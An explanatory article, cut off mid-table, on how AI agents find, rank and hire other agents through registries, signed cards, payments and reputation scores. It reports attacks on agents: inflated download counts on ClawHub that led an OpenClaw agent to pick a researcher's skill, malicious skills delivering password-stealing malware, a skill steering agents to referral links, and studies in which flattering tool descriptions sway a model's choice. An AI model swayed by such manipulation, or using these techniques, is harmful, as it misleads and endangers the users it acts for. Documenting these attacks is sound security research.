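# How AI agents choose other AI agents: registries, auctions and reputation scores

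## What happens when one AI agent hires another

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by taking actions, including calling outside services and paying for them. Some agents now pass parts of their work to agents that other companies run. The agent that hands over a task is the delegating agent, and the agent that offers to do it is the provider agent. Each acts for a principal, the person or organisation that should answer for what the agent does.

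When one AI agent delegates to another, software chooses the provider, often in seconds, whereas an engineer signing up for a code-scanning service would read about it, perhaps ask a colleague, and accept the terms. The software may choose using a registry (a searchable directory of agents or their services), bids from provider agents, or a reputation score, a number computed from records of an agent's past conduct and used to predict its future conduct. The principal may never learn the provider's name. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses "micro commerce" for the small, frequent payments that result when one piece of software buys from another, and distinguishes them from the case where an agent books a flight for a person at an ordinary consumer price.

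### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a small online shop has a bug in its payment code that sometimes charges customers twice when they press the "pay" button twice. The company tells its AI assistant to get the bug fixed and allows it to spend up to $5. The assistant looks for a specialist and finds three provider agents. Agent A is expensive and reliable, agent B is cheap and overconfident, and agent C is new and has no track record.

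The choice is hard. Suppose, for example, that a bad fix costs the shop $20 in refunds and fees before anyone notices. The expected cost of hiring an agent is then its price plus $20 times its chance of failure.

| Agent | Price | Claimed success rate | Real success rate | Expected cost if the claim is true | Real expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 95% | 95% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
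| B | $1.50 | 95% | 60% | $2.50 | $9.50 |
| C | $2.50 | 90% | unknown | $4.50 | unknown |

An assistant that believes the claims hires B, which really costs almost twice as much as A. C would be a better buy than A if it succeeded more than 87.5% of the time, but the assistant cannot know whether it does. The $5 limit helps little because it caps the price but not the $20 loss.

The assistant first searches a registry. Each listing leads to an agent card, a machine-readable file listing a provider agent's name, abilities and address. Some registries follow ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for public records of agents. The assistant then narrows the results to A, B and C, asks each for a bid, and picks one. It may pay at once or put the money in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the buyer accepts the work. When the patch arrives, the assistant has to judge its quality.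 Afterwards it may leave a feedback record, a single stored rating of the provider that counts toward the score the next buyer reads.

| Decision | What the software does | What the company typically sees |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to find | Searches a registry for agents that repair payment code | Nothing |
| Whom to shortlist | Reads the top few results and keeps A, B and C | Nothing, unless someone opens the logs |
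| Whom to hire | Weighs price, claimed success rate and reputation | At best a name and a price |
| When to pay | Sends the money at once or places it in escrow | A small charge, perhaps lumped with others |
| Whom to believe afterwards | Tests the patch, accepts or refuses it, rates the provider | The patch and a message that the bug is gone |

Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for AI agents, already runs a sequence much like this one through its Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). According to Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol*, an undated customer profile, the platform's search engine indexes agents by details including their description, job offerings, success rate, ratings and number of distinct buyers. After the provider delivers, an "evaluator" agent compares the output with the original request and the negotiated terms, and its result decides whether the job counts as completed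 or rejected. One of these evaluators runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model. Software therefore makes even the last decision in the table, and the buyer has to rely on the evaluator as well as the provider. The security survey *SoK* (2026) points out that a compromised evaluator can repeatedly approve fraudulent work or reject honest work.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well AI models spend money, lists several checks that a delegating agent can run itself. Before paying, the agent can compare the seller's quote with the listed price, see whether the quote has expired, and look through its own purchase history. After paying, it can compare what it received with what it asked for, and record the delivery. Agents in the test decide which checks to run, and the shop's assistant can do the same unless the company takes that choice away.

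### The protocols underneath

Three open protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, as the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* explains. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other, agree on a task and follow its progress. x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets software pay for a web service within the request. In the example, the assistant could read the shop's code through MCP, send the job to A through A2A, and pay through x402.

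The two agents collaborate through A2A without sharing memory or internal state, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. The assistant sees A's card, its messages and finally its patch, and has to infer from these how A works.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, describes the payment step, which is very short. The buyer requests something, and the server replies with a price and the web's old status code 402, "Payment Required". The buyer repeats the request with a signed authorization, and an intermediary called a facilitator verifies it and settles the payment on a blockchain. No person reviews anything between the signature and the settlement.

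### Why the company cannot vet the candidates first

A company could give its assistant a list of approved suppliers, which is sensible for recurring work. But somebody has to write the list before the task arrives, and who belongs on it often depends on the task. The shop's assistant may learn only after reading the code that the bug is in a library that handles repeated payment requests. The best agent for that library may be one that nobody at the company has heard of, or one that joined the registry yesterday.

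Speed is another obstacle. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing economic layer in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. Payment records from wallets that use x402, analyzed by the firm Chainalysis and reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), are consistent with this. In late 2025, the median wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before it paid for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was 18 minutes. A developer funds the wallet, often adding more money within a month, and the agent buys what it needs, such as fresh data or an automated code security check, without asking for approval each time.

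Human attention can cost more than the purchase itself. More than 87% of the payments in the Chainalysis figures were for less than ten cents, while one minute of attention from an employee who earns $30 an hour costs 50 cents, at least five times as much. Even for the $5 repair, ten minutes spent comparing A, B and C would cost as much as the whole budget. Controls that companies built for human buying also fit these payments badly. Hodge notes that the payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number of payments, and that the sequence has no place for a confirmation step or a review queue.

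Vetting A would also reveal little about whom A hires. The instructions that Virtuals supplies to agents, as copied on the *Virtual-Protocol* page of the skills.cat catalogue, make hiring a specialist through ACP the default for any task that an agent can delegate. Agents can also sell their own services through ACP. An agent that follows these instructions could take the shop's job and pay a fourth agent, D, to test the patch, which would give D the shop's payment code. *Diagon* (2026) studies a test market of this form, in which agents built on language models post their principals' tasks, submit sealed bids for one another's tasks, and carry out the ones they win.

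Because the company cannot approve each agent, it has to set the rules for choosing them. It can decide which registries the assistant may search, how long a track record a provider needs, which tests a patch must pass, and whether a provider may subcontract the work.

### Hidden quality, hidden effort and false identities

Any such rule has to deal with four problems, two of which economists described long before AI agents existed. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies those two to agents that delegate to other agents.

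Adverse selection occurs when a buyer chooses badly because it lacks information that the provider has about its own quality. In the example, B's operator has seen B fail four times in ten, but the assistant sees only a claimed 95% success rate and a low price, so it hires B.

The damage can spread from one bad purchase to the whole market, as the economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose the shop would tolerate a total expected cost of $6, which is the $5 limit plus the $1 expected loss from hiring A. If the assistant cannot tell A from B and treats them as equally likely, the chance of failure is 22.5% and the expected loss is $4.50. That leaves $1.50 for the price, so A, which asks for $4, drops out. Only B remains, and its expected loss of $8 already exceeds $6, so a buyer who understood this would hire nobody.

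Moral hazard is the temptation to cut effort or cheat when the buyer cannot observe the work. Once A has the job, its operator could switch it to a cheaper AI model or skip the tests, since the assistant will receive only the patch. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why such hidden action is hard to rule out with language models. A provider agent has processed material that the buyer's agent has not, its behavior is hard to predict from its internal parameters, and its explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced its output. Their paper is largely about AI models that develop their own goals, but the problem can arise without such goals because a provider's operator has an ordinary commercial reason to save on computing costs.

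The remaining two problems arise because new identities are easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to distort a ranking or score. For example, B's operator might open two hundred buyer accounts and have each of them give B top marks. Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. After a run of complaints, B's operator might close B's listing and return the next day under a new name. This also hurts C, because an honest newcomer and a cheat who has just changed names both have an empty record, and an assistant that avoids agents without a record will avoid both.

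### Before language models

In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol, which lets computers put work out to bid. A computer with a task to hand out announces it to others on the network, those with suitable capacity send bids, and the first computer awards the contract. A contractor may subcontract by splitting its task and announcing the pieces in turn. Smith demonstrated the scheme on a distributed sensing problem in which all the machines served a common purpose, so none had a reason to exaggerate in a bid.

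In the 1990s, researchers who expected software agents to roam the internet built directories for them. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body that began work in 1996, specified a "directory facilitator" where agents registered descriptions of their services and searched for others. It warned in a later specification that the directory could not guarantee the accuracy of what agents registered, which is the same problem that B's claimed 95% raises.

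eBay worked on the same weakness from the other side, by collecting reports from people who had already traded. From 1996 its buyers and sellers could leave each other positive, neutral or negative ratings, and anyone could look up the total before dealing with a stranger. Sellers could still recruit friends to praise them or open a new account after a bad spell. But a person read the ratings and decided how much to trust them. In the shop's case the assistant does that reading, and it may do so many times a day.

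### The market in 2026

AI agents hire each other on a public, commercial marketplace that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened on June 30, 2026 (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). Developers list agents with their services and prices in one section, and agents post work and look for someone to do it in the other (The Block, *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid*, 2026). The launch followed a private trial with fifty early providers (Ramesh, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, 2026). The first services include a security check that an agent can buy before making a crypto transaction, and market data priced per query (The Paypers, *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*). Another launch partner provides a system for settling disputes.

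The sums agents pay each other are small. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known tracker that reads public blockchain data, showed 413,569 agent-to-agent jobs on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, in autumn 2026. It also showed an all-time total of $1.0 million settled between agents. If the two figures cover the same transactions, the average job brought in about $2.40, close to what C charges.

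Much larger numbers are reported for x402. Grigera Naón gives more than 138 million payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. But anyone with a simple script can make an x402 payment, even to themselves, so the count doesn't show how many came from agents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced $44.1 million on Base and could show that only $187,861 of it reached a service they could name. Hodge tried to isolate the payments that really come from agents and estimated them at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month across three blockchains. The method may undercount, since it treats a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, and many real agents may buy the same thing repeatedly. At A's price, Hodge's estimate would pay for between 1,250 and 2,750 repairs a month.

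## Finding candidates in a registry

A2A requires a provider agent to publish its agent card as a file called agent-card.json in a set folder on the provider's own web domain. It does not give the shop's assistant a list of agents that repair payment code. If the assistant knows A's domain, it can fetch A's card directly. Without the domain or a registry, it would have to try one website after another. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) tried 36.1 million domains for *We Have All the Cards* and collected 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

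### From agent card to address

A's operator starts by writing the card. Version 1.0 of A2A defines fourteen fields, of which eight are mandatory, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists what goes into them. The main entries in A's card might look like this:

| Field | Content of A's card |
|---|---|
| Name | Agent A |
| Description | Repairs payment code. 95% of fixes succeed. |
| Version | 2.3 |
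| Supported interfaces | The web address where A accepts jobs, and the protocol version |
| Capabilities | Sends progress updates during a job |
| Default input and output | Takes source code and text, returns a patch and text |
| Skills | "Fix duplicate charges", with a description, the tags "payments" and "bug repair", and a sample request |
| Provider (optional) | The company that runs A |
| Security schemes (optional) | How a buyer's agent logs in |
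| Signatures (optional) | The operator's digital signature |

The standard has no field for a price or a success rate. A's operator can put its 95% success rate in the card's description, but B's operator can write the same figure in B's, and a format check will accept both.

The operator may then sign the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, software first rewrites the card in a standard form, with the entries in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same card always produces the same string of characters. The software then signs that string with the operator's private key. The signature includes the ID of the matching public key and the address of a key set that contains it. The assistant fetches the key, rebuilds the string from the card it received, and tests the signature. The test fails if the rebuilt string differs from the signed one by even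 a single character.

The address of the key set arrives with the signature, so someone who forges a card for A can sign it with their own key, point to their own key set, and pass the test. The assistant therefore also has to check that the key set belongs to A's domain. It can conclude little from a missing signature, because signing is optional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the assurance exists only where providers choose to sign.

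A registry has to index each agent by what it does. *Agent Directory Service*, a working draft by Muscariello and Polic of Cisco (2026), describes the directory of AGNTCY, an open-source project. The directory arranges skills in a tree, so a search for "text analysis" also finds agents listed under "sentiment analysis". It spreads two indexes across the participating servers. One maps each skill to the records of the agents that list it, and the other maps each record to the servers that hold a copy.

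Suppose 40 records list the skill "code repair" and 25 list the field "payments". The assistant asks for both, and the directory finds the five records that list both: A, B, C and two others. The assistant looks up which servers hold these records and downloads them. Each record's identifier is a hash computed from its content, so the assistant can detect any alteration by recomputing the hash. It then connects to the address in A's record and can offer A the job.

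A listing can fail without any error message. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent infrastructure, a draft entry can pass its check even if the registry has not received or published it. A's operator might notice only that no jobs arrive, but can check the listing by searching for A from an unrelated account. A buyer's search can fail in a similar way. A2A renamed the card file in July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so an assistant that follows an older guide may look for a file that no longer exists.

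### Who may list, and who can remove

AGNTCY's directory is one of several designs in use or under development. The designs differ in how much an operator does before and after an entry appears.

| Design | Who may list | What the registry checks | Who can remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated or company-run directory | Anyone the operator accepts | Whatever the operator chooses | The operator |
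| Official MCP registry | Anyone who controls a GitHub account or a web domain | That control, and the entry's format | The maintainers, who mark it "deleted" but usually leave it readable |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory | Anyone a participating registry permits | The publisher's login and the record's hash | Each participating registry, for its own copy |
| ERC-8004 Identity Registry | Anyone who pays the transaction fee | Control of a blockchain wallet | Nobody |

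Directories can be strict or lax about what they list. GitHub's directory of MCP servers uses signals from code repositories to select entries, according to the software vendor Augment Code. Fetch.ai's Agentverse platform lets any developer register. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Agentverse had more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, but that its search returns at most 10,000 results. This limit matters little to a buyer who needs three candidates, but it makes it harder for an outsider to find out which agents the search leaves out. The paper also describes discovery on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google agent platforms as siloed, which means that a buyer on one may never find a provider on another.

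The official MCP registry lists tools and data services that agents can call, and a provider could offer code repair in that form. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it holds descriptions and pointers to code hosted on other sites. The registry mainly checks that publishers are entitled to the names they use. A publisher who logs in through GitHub can use only names that begin with that account's name. A publisher with a web domain creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in the domain's records or in a file on the website, and proves possession of the private key when logging in. To publish under a company's GitHub name, a person must now be an owner of the company's account, according to Model Context Protocol's authentication guide. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so an employee could have overwritten the employer's listing.

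The maintainers do little beyond checking names. Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy*, they remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but not servers with bugs or security holes. The policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers rely on the sites that host the code, and on other directories that copy the entries, to look for dangerous software. Those directories can keep entries that the maintainers have marked "deleted", so an assistant that reads a copy may still find them.

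AGNTCY's design has no central operator. A publisher logs in with an account at a company such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs the record with it. Each participating organisation sets the permissions for its own registry and can presumably delete its own copy of a bad record, but other registries may keep theirs. Muscariello and Polic's sample entry for a text-analysis agent includes an accuracy of 0.94 and a user rating of 4.2. If such figures are part of a signed record, a buyer can use the hash to check that nobody has altered them since publication, but still has to find out who measured them.

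ERC-8004 is the most open of the four. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, first proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It consists of three registries, each a program on a blockchain:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that the owner can sell. The token can point to a registration file that contains the agent's name, description and addresses, including the address of its A2A card.
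- The Reputation Registry stores feedback records. Each contains the reviewer's wallet address, a number, and up to two labels for what the number measures. The program rejects feedback from the agent's own owner, and a reviewer who withdraws a rating leaves it visible with a mark.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator could repeat the job with its own stake at risk, supply a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, or rely on secure hardware that vouches for the program it runs.

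Registration takes a single transaction, and the owner may leave out the file's address, according to the blockchain company Quicknode. The entry is permanent, so the number and token remain even if the file later disappears from the web. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, in a later revision, says the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. The other two registries are meant to help with that, but by May 2026 nobody had put the Validation Registry into service on the main blockchains that use the standard.

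### Domain names and what they prove

The Agent Name Service (ANS), now a Linux Foundation project, builds on the internet's domain name system, which already directs people to websites. It is meant to let an agent look up who operates another agent and whether that agent's software or ownership has changed. Sine (2026) argues for it in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard and sells domain names, so the company stands to gain if every agent needs a domain name.

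In Sine's main example, a company uses an AI agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. This case is hard for ANS because the only warning sign is the change of ownership, which somebody would have to report. A supplier that buys the whole company behind the agent may not need to change the domain's registration, and Sine does not explain how the sale would be recorded in ANS.

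The other checks have similar limits. Control of a domain proves that whoever answers at an address also runs it. A signature proves that the holder of a certain key published this exact text. B passes both tests, because B's operator does own B's domain and did write that B succeeds 95% of the time. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims. They also consider an attacker who breaks into an honest provider's domain and replaces the card, which buyers then trust because they trusted the provider. A signature helps in that case only if the assistant remembers the provider's old key, since the attacker may be able to replace the published keys as well.

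These checks are still useful because they make it harder for a stranger to pose as A and give A a stable name that a track record can be tied to. ERC-8004 weakens the second benefit by making the identity transferable, so whoever buys A's token also gets A's number and past ratings.

### How many listings lead to a working agent

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains, from ERC-8004's launch on each to May 13, 2026. They tried to download each agent's registration file and checked whether it followed the standard and listed at least one service, meaning an address where a buyer could reach the agent.

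| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never given a file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

The agents in the fourth row total roughly 12,000, or 7% of all registrations. The reasons for failure vary by blockchain. On Ethereum and Base, many owners never supplied a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most did, but the files rarely listed anywhere for a buyer to send a job. Many files look like copies of a template. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description across the three blockchains, 77% used one of just 50 texts.

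Xiong and colleagues rejected any file whose type label did not exactly match the standard. This barely affects the result, because including services in the rejected files raises the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%. A more serious problem is that the 7% is probably too high. The paper's abstract refers to "live" endpoints, but the researchers established only that a file declared a service, not that anything answered at the address.

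On Ethereum and Base, a small share of owners holds a large share of the agents, partly because owners can register many at once. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total. Bulk registration is not necessarily a sign of fraud. One account linked to Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to separate addresses, which looks more like a service registering agents for customers. But because of bulk registration, a thousand entries may represent far fewer independent providers.

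Registries of MCP servers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and tried to start 400 chosen at random from those that users install on their own computers. Only 48.8% started and completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 13.3% needed a password or key that Afsar lacked, and 37.5% failed to start or respond properly, even though the registry's policy is to remove servers that do not work. Afsar tried each server only once, so some failures may have been temporary.

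Servers that run on the internet did no better. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) covers 179 addresses from the official registry and a commercial one. Of these, 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection within five seconds. Working servers can also disappear quickly. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 working servers were unreachable about three days later. If A, B and C disappeared independently at that rate, the chance of all three still being reachable after three days would be about 20%. An established business would probably keep its agent running longer than the many temporary servers in that sample, but an assistant that relies on last week's check still runs a real risk of choosing an agent it can't reach.

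Based on these figures, a random draw of 1,000 registrations from Base would include roughly 150 with a valid file and a declared service. If those services answered as often as the internet-based MCP servers did, about 64 would respond. Among Base agents with a usable description, 2% advertise tools for developers, so perhaps one of the 64 could help the shop. A search by skill would skip most of the irrelevant entries, but it would still return services that don't respond unless someone had filtered them out.

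Xiong and colleagues propose that the standard define a single liveness test to distinguish active agents from reserved names. Search tools would hide any entry that failed and give it no reputation. Each tool now has to invent its own test or go without one. They suggest that the test could check whether the file address works and whether the file follows the standard. These checks would remove most of the empty entries on Ethereum and Base. But on BNB Smart Chain, 83% of agents have a valid file and only 4% also declare a service, so these checks alone would pass tens of thousands of agents that nobody can hire.

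A better test would contact the agent. *OpenAgenet* separates four conditions that operators easily confuse: the program is running, it is ready to accept work, the databases and other services it depends on are available, and it can complete a test task. A program may reply "healthy" while its database is down. Only the test task comes close to showing a buyer whether the agent can do the job.

### Curated lists and open ones

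A curator can run such tests before an entry appears, and can reject obvious fakes. Some evidence suggests that selection helps. Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers chosen by hand, and 16 (66.7%) started, compared with 48.8% of the random sample. The selected servers were also better documented, with 41.5% of their tools lacking labels such as whether a tool can delete data, compared with 58.8% in the random sample. With only 24 servers, chance could account for part of the difference. A third of the selected servers still failed to start, though some may only have needed a password.

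Curating a registry takes a lot of work. The official MCP registry grew by about 195 servers a day between mid-July and late August 2026. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each new server, keeping up would take twelve people working eight hours a day, weekends included, with no time to recheck the 24,000 servers already there. ERC-8004 registrations on BNB Smart Chain settled at around 1,000 a day, which would take more than sixty reviewers. Software can easily test whether a server starts, but it is much harder to establish in half an hour whether its operator is honest, with or without software.

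A curator also decides who gets customers. C, the newcomer, may be a better buy than A, but a curator who requires a track record will keep C out, and C cannot build a record without customers. The operator of a directory may also favor its own agents or those that pay for a place. Open registries avoid this problem at registration because they don't screen agents, but someone still has to decide the order of the search results. Without screening, B's operator can also register under ten different names.

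The official MCP registry is meant to combine the two approaches by accepting almost everyone and leaving selection to the directories that copy its entries. A buyer can switch to another directory without forcing every provider to register again. But this works only if those directories screen the entries. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 3,765 of 14,280 servers on one unofficial marketplace, MCP Market, were valid projects. The rest were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable. That was around the time the official registry opened, and the marketplace may have improved since, but a directory can evidently be large and popular without anyone checking most of its entries.

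A curated directory that tests its entries regularly is a good choice for the shop's routine work. An open registry is worth searching when the curated directory has no suitable agent, or when the directory's prices suggest that the curator is keeping out competition. Either way, the assistant should run its own checks.

### Checks before trusting a listing

Most of these checks take seconds and cost almost nothing, so the assistant can run them on every candidate and start with the cheapest.

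1. **Look up the current status.** An entry in the official MCP registry is active, deprecated or deleted, as the directory Glama (2026) explains. The assistant should read the status in the original registry, because a copy may be out of date.
2. **Open the registration file.** The assistant should drop an ERC-8004 agent that has no file or an unreadable one. Waiting rarely helps: Xiong and colleagues found that among owners who added a file address later, more than 80% on each blockchain did so within a day.
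3. **Fetch the card from the provider's own domain.** If it differs from the registry's copy, one of them is old or false. If the card has a signature, the assistant should test it, check that the key belongs to the same domain, and save the key for next time.
4. **Match the domain to the blockchain entry.** An ERC-8004 agent can publish a file called agent-registration.json on its domain, and the file has to name the same agent as the registry does. Pinata, a file-hosting company, describes this check, which exposes an entry that merely borrows A's web address. The blockchain also shows whether the agent's token has recently changed hands.
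5. **Connect to the agent.** The assistant should do this immediately before asking for a bid, and treat a reply as evidence only that the agent is running.
6. **Send a test task.** The shop's assistant could send a small bug for which it already has the correct fix.

A, B and C could all pass the first five checks, since none of them is lying about who it is. Only the sixth, a test job, measures competence, and it costs money. If B does as well on test bugs as on real ones, it will pass a single test 60% of the time. It would pass three in a row only 22% of the time, compared with 86% for A. But at their normal prices, three test jobs would cost $4.50 from B and $12 from A, and the whole budget for the repair is $5.

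## Shortlisting: how rankings and descriptions steer the choice

The shop's assistant cannot buy test jobs from every agent that claims to repair payment code, so it must first shorten the list using information it can read for free. Two filters do most of the shortening. First, the registry ranks matching entries by similarity to the request, popularity, or paid placement. Then the language model inside the assistant reads the top results and picks one, or a few to ask for bids. Both filters rely heavily on text that the providers wrote about themselves.

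### How a registry ranks by meaning

Many search tools compare the meaning of texts, so that a request to "stop customers paying twice" can find an agent that "fixes duplicate charges". An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The registry converts the buyer's request in the same way and compares it with every description. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

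similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list of numbers for the request and d is the list for the description. To get q · d, the software multiplies each number in q by its counterpart in d and adds up the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three, which stand for payments, bug repair and general programming. The shop's request becomes (4, 3, 0).

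| Agent | What its description stresses | Embedding | Similarity | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Payment code in general | (3, 2, 2) | 0.87 | 95% |
| B | Duplicate charges, in the words buyers use | (4, 3, 1) | 0.98 | 60% |
| C | Many kinds of programming | (2, 1, 2) | 0.73 | unknown |

B's score is 25 / (5 × 5.10), or 0.98, so B ranks first. The calculation doesn't use the success rate. Buyers would benefit if A's operator rewrote A's description to match more requests, but B's operator can rewrite B's description in the same way at no cost.

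Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis (2026), in *Sponsored Discovery Mechanism for the Web of Open Agents*, point out that this kind of matching limits crude lies, because an agent that claims to be good at everything dilutes its description and matches each request less well. But B only has to describe one job attractively, and on an open registry its operator can add nine more listings, each describing a different job.

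### Popularity and the ClawHub incident

A registry can also count how many people have used an entry. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, combined such a count with the meaning of the entry's text in its search score. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an OpenClaw agent installs on its user's computer. A bad skill can do more direct harm than a bad provider agent, but the agent chooses between skills much as the shop's assistant chooses between A, B and C.

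In early 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly raised the download count of a harmless test skill for OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, to more than 4,000, which put it at the top of the chart. Developers in seven countries had installed it before the experiment ended, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*.

By March, ClawHub limited how often one user could add to the count, but researchers at the security company Silverfort found a way around the limit. They published a skill for managing email and calendars and inflated its count until it ranked first in its category. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports about 3,900 runs of the skill in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Each run sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort, which deliberately kept the payload mild. When the researchers asked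 an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs, citing its high score. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort reporting it.

Researchers produced both of these inflated counts, but criminals were using the registry at the same time. *ClawHavoc*, an audit by Koi, another security company, found that 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to belong to a single campaign. The skill's instructions typically told the user to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and other data. By February 16, the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. *From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026) described ClawHub's most downloaded skill at the time, a "Twitter" skill, as a vehicle for malware. Cybersecurity Dive also carried this account.

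The true share of malicious skills is uncertain. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found that only 49 of 2,556 skills, or 1.9%, were likely to be malicious, compared with 11.9% in Koi's first count. The two audits may have used different definitions or covered different dates. Even at the lower rate, an agent that installed 20 skills at random would have a 32% chance of installing at least one malicious skill.

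OpenClaw responded by scanning published skills automatically, which it called "one layer" of defense, and made O'Reilly its lead security advisor. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five malicious skills that the scanning had missed and that were available between February and May 2026. One hid its payload in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, making it large enough for many scanners to skip. Another was presented as an adviser on banks and brokers. It fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through the publisher's referral links, so an agent that chose this skill gave its user biased recommendations. OpenClaw deleted all five skills, and ClawHub announced additional screening with NVIDIA in June.

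### How wording and position change the model's pick

A high rank gets B onto the shortlist, but the assistant's language model still has to choose from it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the provider's wording affects that choice. They took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, each with one tool that could handle it, and added a second tool that was identical except for an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders. A model unaffected by the edit would have used the two tools equally often.

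| Change to the description | GPT-4.1: uses of edited tool per use of original | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the tool and urges its use | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Adds an example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Makes the text longer | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Mentions a well-known company or person | 1.1 to 1.4 | about 1 |
| Claims many users or fans | 1.1 to 1.3 | about 1 |
| Combines several of these | 12.2 | 11.2 |

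Some of these changes might reasonably sway a careful buyer, such as an example of use, which gives the model some information about how the tool works. But the praise had the largest effect of any single change, even though it came with no evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most sensitive to it of the ten models in the wider test, although it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. When offered both a praised tool and the original, it correctly used the praised one in 87.2% of cases and the original in none.

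The models did not get worse at the tasks because both tools did the same thing. A and B, however, do different things. If their listings were otherwise equally attractive and B's wording won it 7.5 jobs for every one A got, the shop would pay an average of $8.97 per repair, compared with $5.00 if it always hired A.

List order had a similar effect. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two tools with identical descriptions, it correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second.

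In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on shopping. In their mock store, ACES, they showed an AI agent eight products in two rows of four and asked it to buy one for a typical person. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The random changes let them separate the effect of a label, for example, from the quality of the product that carries it.

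They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has an attractiveness U and the chance of buying it is its e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. A feature that adds c to U multiplies the product's odds by e^c. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the store adds 1.06 to U, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, a chance of 24.3%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes.

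| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
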